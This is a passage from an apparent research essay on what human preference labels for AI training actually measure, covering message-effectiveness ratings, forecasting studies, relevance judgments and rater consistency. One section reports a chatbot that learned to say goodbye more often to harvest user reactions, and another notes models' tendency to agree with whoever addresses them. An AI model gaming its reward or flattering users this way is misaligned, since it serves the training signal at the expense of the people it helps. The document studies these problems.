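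This resembles the explanation Costello and colleagues gave for their argument ratings. In both explanations, people rate a message higher when it fits what they already partly believe. A campaigner choosing between advertisements can learn about readers from such ratings, but needs information about the advertisements themselves.

A rater who compares two AI answers is also choosing between messages. If she is generous or easily persuaded, that affects her view of both answers, so it has little effect on which one she chooses. The correlation of 0.41 is therefore a poor guide to how often the answer a rater prefers would also change more minds. O'Keefe's 58% is more relevant, but his review covers persuasive messages, many of them for health campaigns. Two AI answers to one question may differ more in quality than two professional advertisements do. That could make the more persuasive answer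 easier to identify, but a rater choosing on a user's behalf may not be looking for it.

### The case for trusting ratings

O'Keefe's figure probably understates how well ratings work, because experiments sometimes misidentify the more persuasive message. When two messages have similar effects, chance differences between the groups who see them can put the weaker one ahead. Suppose that an experiment identifies the truly better message 75% of the time, and that ratings identify it with probability a, independently of the experiment's errors. Ratings and experiment will then agree in a share of pairs equal to

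0.75a + 0.25(1 − a) = 0.25 + 0.5a

For this to equal 0.58, a has to be 0.66. The 75% is invented, but if the experiments contain any error, the true accuracy of the ratings is above 58%. Being right about two times in three would help a campaigner with nothing else to go on, though she would still often choose the wrong advertisement.

Defenders have also tried to show that a good rating leads to persuasion rather than the reverse. *Does perceived message effectiveness cause persuasion or vice versa?* (2007) compared the two directions in five data sets of 119 to 237 people each. The results supported the view that judging a message effective comes first and helps to change attitudes. But in at least two of the data sets, the researchers had measured both at the same time, so their conclusion depends on which statistical model fitted the data better. A reader's earlier opinions could influence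 both her rating and her attitude, and a model that leaves them out might attribute their effect to the rating.

Bigsby, Cappella and Seitz (2013) reduced this problem in *Efficiently and Effectively Evaluating Public Service Announcements*. They showed 1,139 smokers four anti-smoking advertisements each, chosen at random from 100. According to a National Communication Association account of the study, they wanted to know whether perceived effectiveness came before or after actual effectiveness. They therefore scored each advertisement using everyone's ratings of it, instead of relying on each smoker's own reaction.

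With this method, a smoker who is about to quit can't make her four advertisements look good by liking them, because her ratings are only a small part of each score. Bigsby and colleagues present the results as further evidence that ratings are useful. O'Keefe objects that each smoker saw four advertisements before reporting any intention to quit, so the study can't isolate the effect of a single one. That is true, and it means the study can't rank the 100 advertisements by their effects. But whether a smoker saw highly rated advertisements was random, so a link between those scores and intentions would be better evidence than the usual correlation between a person's own rating and attitude.

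The most direct recent defence is a randomised trial. Ma, Gottfredson and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the longitudinal relationship between perceived and actual message effectiveness*, assigned 1,514 American adolescents to watch either anti-vaping advertisements or control videos at three visits over three weeks. Those who saw the advertisements were less open to vaping at the end. They had also rated their videos higher at the first visit, and those early ratings predicted each adolescent's openness to vaping at every later visit.

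Ma and colleagues had videos rated on whether they were likely to affect behaviour and on whether they were likely to make people take in the message. The ratings of likely effect on behaviour statistically accounted for the whole difference between the advertisements and the control videos (a standardised effect of −0.30), while the ratings of whether people would take in the message accounted for only a small part of it (−0.04). The choice of question therefore seems to matter a good deal, even when both questions are about effectiveness.

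The trial compared anti-vaping advertisements with control videos, which is an easier test of ratings than choosing between two advertisements with the same aim. Ratings could do well on it and still do poorly on O'Keefe's 151 pairs. The analysis also can't rule out that some adolescents were first put off vaping by the advertisements and then rated them as likely to have that effect.

Campaigners who don't trust ratings can measure attitude change directly. O'Keefe's *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* (2021) supports this, drawing on 317 studies of 22 ways to vary a message. The difference in effectiveness between two versions of a message was very similar whether researchers measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour, so a message that changes attitudes more should usually change behaviour more too. AI conversations may be an exception, given the earlier finding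 that their effects on attitudes and on behaviour can be uncorrelated.

Measuring attitude change also requires many readers. Suppose one message shifts attitudes by two points more than another, and individual shifts have a standard deviation of 20 points. An experiment would need about 1,570 readers per message to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A panel of a few dozen people can rate both messages in an afternoon, which helps explain why campaigners still use ratings.

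## Can people tell what will persuade or serve somebody else?

Campaigners ask panels to rate messages aimed at people like the panel members. A rater choosing for the van driver has to work out how a stranger would react or what he needs, and she may get this wrong even if she is sincere.

### Predicting which campaign messages work

Political consultants are paid to predict what will persuade other people. *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public* (Broockman, Kalla and colleagues, 2024) tested how well they do this, with 172 short messages that American campaigners had used on 21 issues, including student debt and border security. For example, one message in favour of legalising marijuana cited a poll in which 66% of people supported it, and one against warned that legalisation would increase drug-related crime.

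The researchers randomly assigned 23,167 people to read either messages on three issues or no messages, and then asked for their opinions. They used the resulting 67,215 observations to estimate each message's effect relative to the control group. They then asked 1,524 political practitioners and 21,247 members of the public to predict those effects. The practitioners made 22,763 predictions, about 15 each, and the public made 63,442, about three each.

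Both groups did barely better than chance. Among the practitioners, 91% had helped to develop political messages and 65% had worked in politics for more than a decade, according to *No-one is good at judging spin*, an article in the science magazine Cosmos. But highly experienced practitioners and self-described experts on an issue did no better than the rest.

Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024) explains that members of the public expected messages to move people further than they did, while practitioners expected smaller effects. Once Broockman and colleagues accounted for this difference, practitioners did not predict meaningfully better. A forecaster can be wrong about the size of every effect and still put the messages in the right order, which is mostly what a rater needs to do when choosing between two answers. If three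 messages move people by 1, 2 and 3 points, someone who predicts 11, 12 and 13 would pick the best one, while someone who predicts 3, 2 and 1 has the average exactly right but would pick the worst.

As with O'Keefe's 58%, errors in the measured effects could explain some of the apparent failure, since there were only about 390 observations per message, including the control group's. These errors affect the comparison between practitioners and the public less, because both groups predicted the same measured effects.

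In *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor*, a newsletter article about an interview with Broockman, Stafford writes that the practitioners also disagreed with one another. They were not all following the same mistaken rule of thumb that better training might have corrected.

Experts did better in another study. *Academics are more specific and practitioners more sensitive forecasting interventions* compared 14,076 forecasts by 1,181 people with the results of an experiment on 32,059 participants. The experiment tested ways to reduce hostility between political parties, support for undemocratic practices, and support for political violence. Academics and practitioners both outperformed the public. Academics were better at identifying interventions that would not work (specificity), while practitioners were better at identifying those that would (sensitivity). High sensitivity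 alone is easy to achieve, because a forecaster who expects every intervention to work will identify all the successful ones.

In *Politicizing mask-wearing*, 1,034 people forecast how seven messages would affect Republicans and Democrats. Their forecasts correlated with the results, and academics and practitioners were more accurate than laypeople.

These forecasters probably had an easier task because the interventions differed more than two short campaign messages do. Two AI answers can also differ a great deal, so Broockman and colleagues' result is a better guide to a rater's accuracy when both answers are fluent and make a reasonable case. Unlike the practitioners, the rater has a prompt written by the person she is judging for, but she has to predict that one person's reaction instead of an average over thousands of people.

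### Overestimating how easily other people are swayed

In 1983, W. Phillips Davison described what he called the third-person effect, people's tendency to think that messages sway others more than themselves. The public's inflated predictions fit the part of this claim about other people, as do the mask-wearing forecasts, in which every group, including experts, overestimated the effects. Neither result shows whether people think messages sway them less, since someone who overestimates a message's effect on others might overestimate its effect on herself by just as much.

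For a rater who wants to protect the user from being misled, the effect would make persuasive answers look more dangerous than they are. Suppose an answer tells the van driver what the charge would cost him each week, which is worth 1 unit to him, but also says that his van is exempt. The rater is nearly sure that the exemption is false. With the gains and losses used earlier, relying on it would cost him 2.8 units on average. If he relies on it with probability q, her score for the whole answer is

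score = 1 − 2.8q

If q is really 0.3, the answer scores +0.16 and narrowly beats one that only sends him to the council, which scores 0. But if she thinks he is gullible and puts q at 0.6, the answer scores −0.68 and she picks the council answer, even though her facts about the exemption are the same.

When she believes a claim, overestimating the driver's trust in it makes the answer look more useful instead. She would therefore overprotect him from claims she rejects and give too much credit to claims she accepts, including any false ones that have fooled her. If she also thinks persuasion mostly happens to other people, she has less reason to recheck the claims she accepts.

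### Imagining the other person, or asking

An obvious remedy is to tell raters to put themselves in the user's position, and most people expect this to work. Eyal, Steffel and Epley (2018), in *Perspective Mistaking*, described tests of this kind to 336 people, and 68% predicted that participants who tried to adopt the other person's perspective would be more accurate than those not instructed to.

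Across 25 experiments, researchers found no consistent evidence that trying to take another person's perspective helps people judge that person more accurately. In the first 15, participants judged strangers, for example by naming the emotion on a face or deciding whether a smile was fake. Those who tried to take the stranger's perspective took longer and reported trying harder to consider it, but were slightly less accurate, by about a quarter of a standard deviation.

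Participants in the next nine experiments knew something about the other person. Some predicted which activities or opinions their romantic partner would like, and others predicted the tastes of someone they had just met. The instruction made their predictions slightly less accurate on one measure, with no reliable difference on two others.

Perspective taking did reduce egocentrism, people's reliance on their own view, in a test designed to detect it. Eyal and colleagues stress that this is different from becoming more accurate. Suppose a rater would score an answer 70 out of 100 for herself, but predicts 50 for the user because she remembers that he may be different. If his real score is 40, her error falls from 30 points to 10. If it is 65, she has adjusted too far, and her error rises from 5 points to 15.

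The final experiment compared imagining a partner's perspective with asking the partner directly. In each of 104 couples, one partner predicted, on a scale from −3 to 3, how the other would respond to 20 statements, such as one about whether they would like to spend a year in London or Paris. Some predictors first spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life as if they were living it. Others spent that time asking their partner about all or half of the statements. Predictors in the control group used whatever strategy they thought best.

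| What the predictor did first | Average error, in scale points | Exact matches out of 20 | Matches the predictor expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used any strategy | 1.46 | 4.9 | 12.6 |
| Imagined the partner's day | 1.71 | 4.0 | 13.5 |
| Asked about the even-numbered statements | 1.15 | 7.4 | 14.5 |
| Asked about the odd-numbered statements | 1.21 | 6.4 | 13.5 |
| Asked about every statement | 0.88 | 8.6 | 14.8 |

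Random guessing would produce about 2.9 exact matches. Predictors who imagined their partner's day had a larger average error than the control group. They also made fewer exact matches, but that difference could be due to chance. Predictions were clearly more accurate when people asked their partner. But people had little idea which method worked, since every group expected to get at least 12 statements exactly right.

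Predictors who asked about half the statements improved only on that half. The researchers had chosen largely unrelated statements, so learning someone's opinion about Paris did not help predictors guess that person's opinion about the police. Similarly, a rater who learns that the driver wants a short answer may still not know whether he would accept a confident guess about the exemption.

People can still judge for someone else with some accuracy. Control participants could already consider their partner's perspective, and their predictions correlated at 0.50 with the partner's real opinions. The experiments tested whether an instruction to imagine adds anything, and it seems to add no information about the other person. Guidelines that describe a persona do add some, so they may work better than an instruction that only says "imagine you are the user". For an ordinary prompt, though, the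 rater usually can't ask the user.

### Judging what a searcher needs

An answer can serve a user well without persuading him, so testing whether people can predict persuasion doesn't show whether they can tell what will serve somebody else. Search engine researchers have studied a task closer to this second kind of judgment. They ask people called assessors to read a query and mark which documents are relevant to it, then use these marks to score search systems. Some assessors wrote the query themselves and know what they were looking for, while others have to infer it, much as a rater infers what the van driver needs.

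*Relevance assessment* (Bailey, Craswell and colleagues, 2008) compared three kinds of assessor. "Gold standard" assessors had written the queries and were experts in the kind of search task involved. "Silver standard" assessors were experts who had not written the queries, and "bronze standard" assessors were not experts and had not written the queries. Comparing gold with silver comes closest to isolating the advantage of being the person who asked, because both groups were experts.

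The three groups showed little agreement about which documents were relevant. Replacing one group's judgments with another's made small but consistent changes to the systems' scores and rankings.

In earlier comparisons at the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), which runs shared tests of search systems, different assessors also agreed weakly, yet their marks ranked the systems in nearly the same order. The Kendall correlations between the rankings were between 0.89 and 0.95. This statistic takes every pair of systems and subtracts the share that the two rankings put in opposite orders from the share they put in the same order:

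τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / all pairs

If there are no ties, a correlation of 0.89 means that the rankings put about 94% of pairs in the same order, and 0.95 means about 97%.

People who agree only weakly about documents can still agree strongly about systems, because many of their errors cancel out. If search system X serves the searcher better on 300 of 500 queries and system Y on the other 200, an outside assessor who gets a random quarter of the verdicts wrong will credit X with about 275 wins and Y with about 225. X still comes first despite the 125 mistakes.

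Now suppose a second assessor makes only 100 mistakes, all on queries where X was better. She prefers Y's documents on these queries because they repeat the words of the query and look relevant to someone who doesn't know what the searcher wanted. X gets 200 wins and Y gets 300, so she ranks the systems wrongly even though she made fewer mistakes than the first assessor. The consistent shifts that Bailey and colleagues found, though small, are a reason to worry about this second kind of error.

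A reward model also learns from many labels, so it should be fairly robust to raters who misjudge users in unrelated ways, but not to a mistake they share, such as assuming that everyone wants a long answer. Even when the errors cancel in the totals, the people who typed the 125 misjudged queries would still have preferred the other result.

*Variations in Relevance Judgments* (2025) repeated this kind of test with a modern collection, the 2019 deep learning track at TREC. Two secondary assessors rejudged the documents for every query. They too agreed little with the official assessors, but the ranking of systems again stayed stable. This study compared official assessors with later ones, whereas Bailey and colleagues compared people who wrote the queries with people who didn't.

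The researchers also scored the human assessors as though they were search systems. They used nDCG@10, which measures on a scale from 0 to 1 how close a system's first ten results come to the best possible order under the official marks, with documents near the top counting for more. By this measure, the researchers could no longer meaningfully distinguish the best systems from the human assessors. They put a reasonable upper bound at about 0.81 because people judge relevance differently. A system that scores well above that may be matching the official assessors' particular preferences instead of finding documents that other people would consider more relevant.

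Query authors make mistakes too. In one later experiment, they re-examined documents that they had rejected but non-expert outsiders had accepted, and decided that almost half were relevant. So a rater who disagrees with the user is not always wrong. She might notice that an answer covers the council's exemptions, while the driver dismisses the answer because he is in a hurry.

### Wrong about the user, or back to one's own view?

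When a rater's choice differs from the user's, she may have tried to judge for him and misunderstood what he wanted, or she may have stopped trying and reported her own preference. The label is the same in either case, and researchers often can't tell from the size of the error which happened.

Suppose a van driver rates an answer at 30 out of 100, and two raters who would give it 80 and 20 themselves each predict his rating. If both wrongly assume that van drivers are indifferent to this sort of answer, they might each predict 55, an error of 25 points. If both instead slip back towards their own views, they might predict 75 and 25, errors of 45 and 5 points, which also average 25. The second mistake can be recognized because predictions about the same user vary with the rater's own view.

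Stafford thinks something like this happens in campaigns, where young, progressive staff may mistake what works on them for what works on swing voters. This is plausible, but if it were the main reason practitioners predicted poorly, those who resembled the public more should have done better. Broockman and colleagues found that demographics did not meaningfully explain differences in practitioners' accuracy. This is only weak evidence against Stafford's explanation, because nearly all the practitioners were close to chance, so there was little difference in accuracy to explain.

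A study could test for slipping by collecting three answers: the user's own rating (U), the rater's prediction of it (P), and the rating she would give for herself (R). A regression would then separate the two influences on her prediction:

P = a + bU + cR + error

If raters' predictions vary with what the user actually thinks, b will be large. If their predictions shift toward their own views, c will be above zero. If raters share a mistaken idea of users, b can be small even when c is near zero.

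A rater's predictions can resemble her own opinions and still be accurate, so checking for a resemblance isn't enough to judge them. In Eyal and colleagues' final experiment, people who had asked their partner about every statement made the most accurate predictions of any group, yet their predictions correlated at 0.53 with their own opinions, compared with 0.35 in the control group. Partners may have agreed about many things. The predictors also gave their own opinions last, so the conversation could have changed those opinions.

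Studies should therefore use raters and users who differ in known ways. *Divergence between predicted and actual perception of climate information* used part of this design, dividing both forecasters and readers into climate sceptics, moderates and advocates, and comparing the forecasters' predictions of how persuasive news articles would be for each group of readers. If sceptics and advocates predict different effects on the same moderates, at least one group is wrong. The difference might come from their own reactions to the articles, but they might also know different moderates or have different stereotypes of them.

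Random assignment could rule that out. Researchers would first record users' ratings of several answers about the driving charge. They would then randomly assign half of the raters to read a persuasive article in favour of the charge, and ask all the raters to predict the users' ratings. The users would have given their ratings without seeing the article, so it couldn't have affected those ratings. If the article raises raters' own opinion of the charge and also raises their predictions for answers that support it, their own views are affecting their predictions.

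Even then, a rater might be using her own reaction as evidence about the user, which is sensible if she knows nothing else about him. The researchers could tell half of the raters in each group something relevant about him, such as that he has campaigned against the charge for years. A rater who was using her own reaction as evidence should now rely on it much less. If the article still moves her predictions just as much, she is probably giving her own view instead of predicting his.

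## Does changing the wording change what the label records?

Telling raters to judge on the user's behalf helps only if it changes how they judge. Research on campaign messages gives some reason to doubt that it does, because people asked how effective a message is often decide for themselves whose reaction to consider.

### Whom raters have in mind

Dillard and Ye (2008), in *The perceived effectiveness of persuasive messages*, had 155 students and 100 community members rate messages and report which people or groups they had thought about. Most had thought of more than one, and their choices varied by message and by judge. Ratings were higher when judges had more people or groups in mind.

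Suppose one anti-smoking advertisement makes a rater think only of herself, while another also reminds her of her brother and two colleagues. She might rate the second higher because she can picture more people responding to it, even if it would persuade none of them more than the first would. Dillard and Ye call this an upward bias. But the participants chose whom to think about, so finding an advertisement effective may also make it easier to think of people it would help.

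Naming the person in the question removes some of this freedom. In *When Distant Others Matter More*, 355 participants evaluated two public service announcements about preventing child abuse. They estimated that the average American parent would judge the announcements more favourably than they or a close peer would.

The study also found that persuasion was associated with participants' judgements for themselves and for a close peer for one announcement, but with the judgement they attributed to the average parent for the other. Two announcements are too few to show which kind of message calls for which question, but the result is a reason not to use ratings for oneself and ratings for other people interchangeably.

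Some questionnaires add ratings of how convincing a message is to predictions of its effect on other people. *Exploring the Interplay Between Message Format, Need for Cognition and Personal Relevance*, an experiment on messages about exercise, used a scale of three questions, each worth 0 to 3 points. The first was "Was the material convincing?", which doesn't specify to whom. The second was whether inactive people of the participant's age would become more active after reading the material, and the third was whether it would help convince friends and family. A participant who scores the questions 3, 1 and 1 gets the same total as one who scores them 1, 2 and 2, although the first participant found the material convincing and the second mainly expected it to work on others.

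*On the Conceptual Ambiguity Surrounding Perceived Message Effectiveness* argues that measures are inconsistent between studies because researchers have done little work on what such ratings mean. It also notes that most research in this area is about effects on the rater. If Dillard and Ye's participants are typical, many raters were also thinking of other people.

### What "quality" means in collections of arguments

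Researchers who build software to find or write arguments have also needed labels, and have worded their questions in several ways. In *Automatic Argument Quality Assessment* (2019), Toledo, Gretz and colleagues at IBM, whose Project Debater took part in the preschool debate, collected 6,257 short arguments on 11 topics such as flu vaccination and self-driving cars. They used two wordings on the same material.

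In the first task, annotators saw one argument at a time. The question began "Disregarding your own opinion on the topic" and asked whether they would recommend that a friend use the argument "as is" in a speech for that side. An argument's score was the share of annotators who said yes. In the second task, annotators saw two arguments for the same side and chose the one that "would have been preferred by most people".

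The friend question explicitly calls for a third-person stance and resembles the request for a council speech. The second question calls for a prediction of what most people would prefer, and a rater could expect them to prefer an argument that she would advise a friend to avoid.

Annotators agreed with one another much less on the friend question. Toledo and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two people agree only as often as chance would produce and 1 when they always agree:

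κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The average kappa was 0.1 for the friend question and 0.42 for the comparison. If two annotators each say yes half the time, they would agree on 50% of arguments by chance, so a kappa of 0.1 means they agree on 55% and a kappa of 0.42 means they agree on 71%.

The annotators may have had different standards for saying yes, so their low agreement doesn't show that people can't judge on a friend's behalf. They seem to have read carefully, since their kappa was 0.69 when they identified which side an argument supported. Suppose two annotators rank ten arguments in the same order, but one would recommend the best seven and the other only the best one. They would give the same answer on four of the ten, and their kappa would be about 0.09. If they compared the arguments in pairs, they would agree every time.

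In 75% of pairs, the argument with the higher score on the friend question also won the direct comparison, and this rose to 84.3% when the scores differed by more than 0.5. All the pairs should have been fairly easy to judge, because the researchers had picked arguments whose scores differed by at least 0.2.

The two tasks disagreed on the remaining quarter of pairs, but the wording may not be the reason. The tasks differed in format as well as in whom they mentioned, and the scores from the friend question were noisy. When Toledo and colleagues split the annotators into two groups, the groups' scores for the same arguments correlated at only 0.53. A cleaner test would show everyone the same pairs, then ask half of them which argument they would recommend to a friend and the other half which one most people would prefer.

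The study also can't show whether annotators managed to disregard their own opinions, because the researchers didn't compare the ratings with those opinions. The researchers limited the problem in the second task by pairing arguments from the same side. An annotator who opposes a driving charge can't vote against it if both arguments support it, though she can still choose the one that came closer to convincing her. AI answers to the same question may reach opposite conclusions, so a rater's own opinion can affect the label more.

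An earlier collection by Ivan Habernal and Iryna Gurevych recorded which of two arguments was more convincing. Toledo and colleagues report that always choosing the longer argument matches 76% of the labels in a filtered version of that collection, compared with 55% in IBM's. This gap may come from how the arguments were selected, rather than from people rewarding length when asked what is convincing. IBM accepted only arguments of 8 to 36 words and paired those of similar length, so length had little chance to matter. The earlier arguments came from online debate sites and varied much more in length.

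IBM's next collection contained 30,497 arguments on 71 topics. *The Touché23-ValueEval Dataset for Identifying Human Values behind Arguments* (2023) quotes the collection's definition of high quality, which is that a person preparing a speech would be likely to use the argument as it stands. This definition concerns what a speaker would do, while annotators answering the friend question say what they would advise. The answers would differ for a catchy but misleading statistic, which many speakers would use but a good friend would tell them to leave out.

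"Quality" can also mean something unrelated to persuasion. The chatbot in *Debbie, the Debate Bot of the Future* (2017) chose its arguments using a quality score that ran from hard to easy to interpret, meant to reflect how easily a reader could understand the argument from one sentence without context. A weak argument such as "Ban all cars because cars are bad" would presumably score well because it is easy to understand. A developer who combined these collections because they all contain quality scores would be training a model on scores that measure several different things.

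### Judging persuasion on ChangeMyView

On the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters acknowledge a change of view by awarding the reply a symbol called a delta. Because the delta comes from the person whose belief is at issue, it is closer to a measure of adoption than an outsider's rating is.

*Change My View?* (2026) distinguishes three outcomes that researchers might count as successful persuasion. The poster may abandon her view, revise it, or concede that a reply makes good points without fully changing her mind. The last is largely approval. A delta also lacks a control group and records only what the poster chose to say in public.

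OpenAI has also used material from the forum, in an evaluation where human raters scored how persuasive replies were. Like the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the evaluation is about persuasion, but its outcome is a rating, as in training data. A high score could mean that the reply convinced the rater, that she expected it to convince the poster, or that she thought it was well argued. The evaluation didn't measure changes in the raters' own beliefs, so the scores can't show that the replies changed anyone's mind. Deltas could help check the scores for the forum's old human replies, but newly written AI replies have no deltas to compare with.

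*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) had language models, rather than people, judge the same replies from two standpoints. The study used 3,016 pairs of replies from ChangeMyView, each with one reply that had earned a delta and one that hadn't. Eight models judged each reply on its own under two sets of instructions. In the first-person version, the model played the poster and decided whether the reply had changed its view. In the third-person version, the model predicted, as an outside observer, whether the reply would have changed the poster's view.

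All eight models said yes less often as observers, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite changed the most. The researchers report its two kinds of error. Because exactly half of the replies had earned a delta, the other figures can be calculated by subtraction.

| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Playing the poster | Observing |
|---|---|---|
| Missed a reply that had earned a delta | 8.0% | 38.2% |
| Accepted a reply that had not | 37.6% | 8.6% |
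| Said yes (calculated) | 79.6% | 20.4% |
| Correct (calculated) | 54.4% | 53.2% |

Changing the standpoint cut the share of yes answers from about 80% to about 20%, but the model was barely more accurate than chance from either standpoint. Someone who saw only the overall accuracy would have thought the instructions made no difference. None of the models did well at playing the poster. The best, GPT-5.5, was right about 59% of the time.

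Chen and colleagues found that the fall was larger for replies that used logic or evidence (23.5 to 26 percentage points) than for those that relied only on emotion, credibility or both (13.9 to 19.7). This difference could reverse which of two replies came out ahead in some comparisons, which an equal fall would not have done. But replies without any logic or evidence made up less than 3% of the total, so the difference depends on very few texts.

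We probably can't infer from these results which way human raters would move. The third-person effect would lead people to predict more persuasion when judging for somebody else, but the models predicted less. Chen and colleagues suggest that the models gave in more readily as posters because the argument was addressed to them directly, and language models tend to agree with whoever addresses them. A human rater reads both answers on a screen, and neither was written to win an argument with her.

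### Consistent answers to the wrong question

Developers often use consistency to decide which raters to trust, and Ghafouri and colleagues tested how much this choice affects the results. They used PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 annotators rated how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100. Here the wording of the prompts changed while the question stayed the same.

The researchers found three pairs of prompts that had the same meaning but different wording. In 16.7% of 281 comparisons, an annotator's ratings of the two versions differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to an equivalent request in more technical language. She may not have understood the second request, but her label doesn't record whether she did.

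Ratings sometimes varied even for identical text. In another dataset, PRISM, one annotator saw the same exchange three times and rated it 10, 50 and 100. The user had written "Hello" and the AI had offered to help. Ghafouri and colleagues think that ratings like these reflect no preference, because a greeting contains so little to have a preference about.

Removing the most inconsistent annotators from PluriHarms reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. According to the abstract, this filtering also moved average ratings by more than 13 points. In the detailed results, however, 13.19 points is the gap between the more and less consistent halves of the annotators, with the more consistent half seeing more harm. If both halves rated the same number of prompts, removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only half that gap, about 6.6 points.

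Either figure is large enough to matter, and inconsistency clearly isn't random noise that cancels out. But this doesn't show that the consistent annotators were right. Some of the link may come from the scale, since a person who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to contradict herself. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent annotators would produce better reward models.

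Consistency checks also miss raters who steadily answer a different question from the one the researchers meant. Such a check can even favor the less accurate rater. In an invented example, two raters each judge 100 pairs of answers on behalf of users, then judge them all again. The first always picks the answer that convinces her, which is also the one that serves the user in 70 of the pairs. The second tries to work out what the user needs and is right 80% of the time, with random mistakes.

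| | First rater | Second rater |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the answer that serves the user | 70% | 80% |
| Gives the same answer the second time | 100% | 68% |
| Majority of five raters like her is right | 70% | 94% |

The 68% is the chance that the second rater is right both times plus the chance she is wrong both times (0.8² + 0.2²). A developer who filters by consistency will keep the first rater and drop the second, which lowers the share of correct labels. The last row assumes that raters like the first all make the same mistakes, while raters like the second make mistakes independently.

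Ghafouri and colleagues also suggest interviewing raters about what they took a word such as "helpful" to mean. Another tool they suggest is checking for differential item functioning, which occurs when two groups who otherwise answer alike answer a particular question differently. If raters who know about road charges and raters unfamiliar with them give similar ratings to most AI responses but different ratings to those with confident statistics, the two groups may be judging different things. This method only detects differences between groups, so it would miss the problem if every rater reported what convinced her.

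### An experiment on AI answers

Researchers could get around that by showing human raters the same pairs of AI answers and randomly assigning each rater to one of two wordings of the question, "Which answer is better for you?" or "Which answer is better for the user who wrote this?" They would also measure what each rater believed before and after reading the answers. None of the studies described above combines these steps.

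Suppose the raters live in a city that is considering a driving charge, so that "better for you" means something to them. Each rater first rates her support for the charge from 0 to 100. She then reads answer A, which argues for it, and answer B, which argues against it, chooses between them, and rates her support again. The answers need to take opposite sides because, if they agreed, a change in her support wouldn't show which one had caused it. A control group would read two answers about something else.

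The order of the questions could affect the results. A rater who has just picked answer A may say she supports the charge to seem consistent, so half of the raters should state their final opinion before choosing. Asking for a rater's opinion at the start might also make her think about her own view when she should be thinking about the user. Some raters should skip that first question to show whether asking it changes the choices.

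Comparing how many people choose A under each wording can miss a change in what the labels record. Suppose each group has 100 raters, half of whom support the charge. Under "for you", all 50 supporters choose A and all 50 opponents choose B. Under "for the user", supporters and opponents both split evenly, because the answers are about equally useful. Both groups choose A 50% of the time, so a reward model would learn the same thing from each, even though only the "for you" labels record the raters' politics.

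The analysis should therefore measure how closely each rater's choice follows her own change of mind:

P(chooses A) = σ(a + bM + cW + dMW)

M is the number of points the rater moved towards A's position, and W is 0 for the "for you" wording and 1 for "for the user". The coefficient linking M to her choice is b under the first wording and b + d under the second. If b is 0.08 and a is zero, a rater who moved 10 points towards A has a 69% chance of choosing it for herself. If d is −0.06 and c is zero, that falls to 55% when she chooses for the user. If d is zero, the wording has not weakened the link. The same regression with her initial opinion in place of M would detect the influence of opinion on raters who might not have moved, such as the supporters and opponents in the example above.

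A link between persuasion and choice that remains under the "for the user" wording would still be hard to interpret, because a well-reasoned answer may both change the rater's mind and help the user. To separate these effects, the researchers could include some requests for which they know the right choice. For the van driver, one answer would claim an exemption that doesn't exist and the other would tell him to ask the council. Half of the raters would see the false claim in plain prose and half in confident prose. If the confident version leads more raters to believe in the exemption and more to choose that answer for the driver, persuasion is affecting labels that are supposed to be about him.

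They should also include the request for a council speech in favour of the charge, with a good speech and a poor one that ends up criticising the charge. Raters who oppose the charge have a reason to prefer the poor speech themselves, but no reason to think it is better for the user. If they make the same choices under both wordings, they may not have noticed the instruction, and finding no difference on the other requests would be weak evidence that the wording has no effect.

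The experiment would have to be fairly large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 55% in the share choosing an answer, it needs about 1,560 independent labels for each wording. For a rise to 60%, it needs about 390. Repeated labels from the same rater would add less information than labels from different raters. Estimating d would probably take even more labels, because most raters won't change their minds much.

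## Which judgement should a training label record?

A developer who knows how raters respond to each wording still has to choose what to ask them. A label can record how well an answer would serve the user, which answer the rater prefers for herself, how strongly she believes an answer's claims, or how much the answer changed her attitude. The choice matters more the harder the developer trains on the labels, because further training produces more answers that score well, including some that nobody anticipated when writing the guidelines.

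### Four things a label can measure

Suppose the van driver writes that the new charge is an outrage and asks whether he will have to pay it. For each kind of label, the table gives a reply that could earn a very high score without being good for him.

| What the label records | A bad reply that could score well | Uses that suit the label |
|---|---|---|
| Judged service to the user | A convincing but false claim that his van is exempt | General assistants, if raters can look things up |
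| The rater's own preference | Warm agreement that the charge is an outrage | Tone and style, and research on how tastes differ |
| The rater's belief in the claims | "Some vehicles are exempt and others are not" | Factual questions, alongside a measure of usefulness |
| Measured attitude change | A long case for the charge, which he didn't ask for | Research on persuasion, and tests of finished models |

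A rater's judgement of how well a response would serve the user comes closest to capturing what most people want from a general assistant. But the model learns what raters think would help, so training also rewards false claims that raters believe and habits they wrongly think users like.

A model trained on people's own preferences learns to please them, or to do whatever else tends to happen when they are pleased. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a chatbot trained to earn more "love" reactions from users. People tend to give these reactions at the end of a conversation, so the model said goodbye more often. The share of its messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8% in the most heavily trained version, which in one case said goodbye to a user who had only typed "ok". The paper suggests rewarding the reaction only when a separate helpfulness score is high,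 instead of adding the two scores together.

A label based on belief has a different weakness, because the rater can be almost certain of a claim that doesn't help the driver, such as that some vehicles are exempt and others are not. A model trained only on raters' credence would learn to make safe claims, repeat what raters already think, and write in whatever style makes them confident. Their credence is more useful as one part of a label, especially if they have checked the claim.

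The *Levers* study showed that developers can train a reward model on belief change, but someone has to decide which direction of change counts as success. If any movement towards the answer's position counts, the model gets no reward for telling the driver something useful that he already believed, and it gets the most reward on subjects where people's opinions move easily. A health campaign might have a good reason to train on attitude change, since its organisers have already decided what they want people to believe, but it would still need a separate check on accuracy. For a general assistant, attitude change is more useful for testing the finished model, for example to find out whether its false claims persuade people as well as its true ones do.

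### Why should a developer accept a rater's verdict?

Choosing what to measure does not explain why the developer should accept a rater's judgement of it. Coyne describes three possible roles for annotators, which he calls extension, evidence and authority. These roles differ most clearly when a system's designers disagree with a label.

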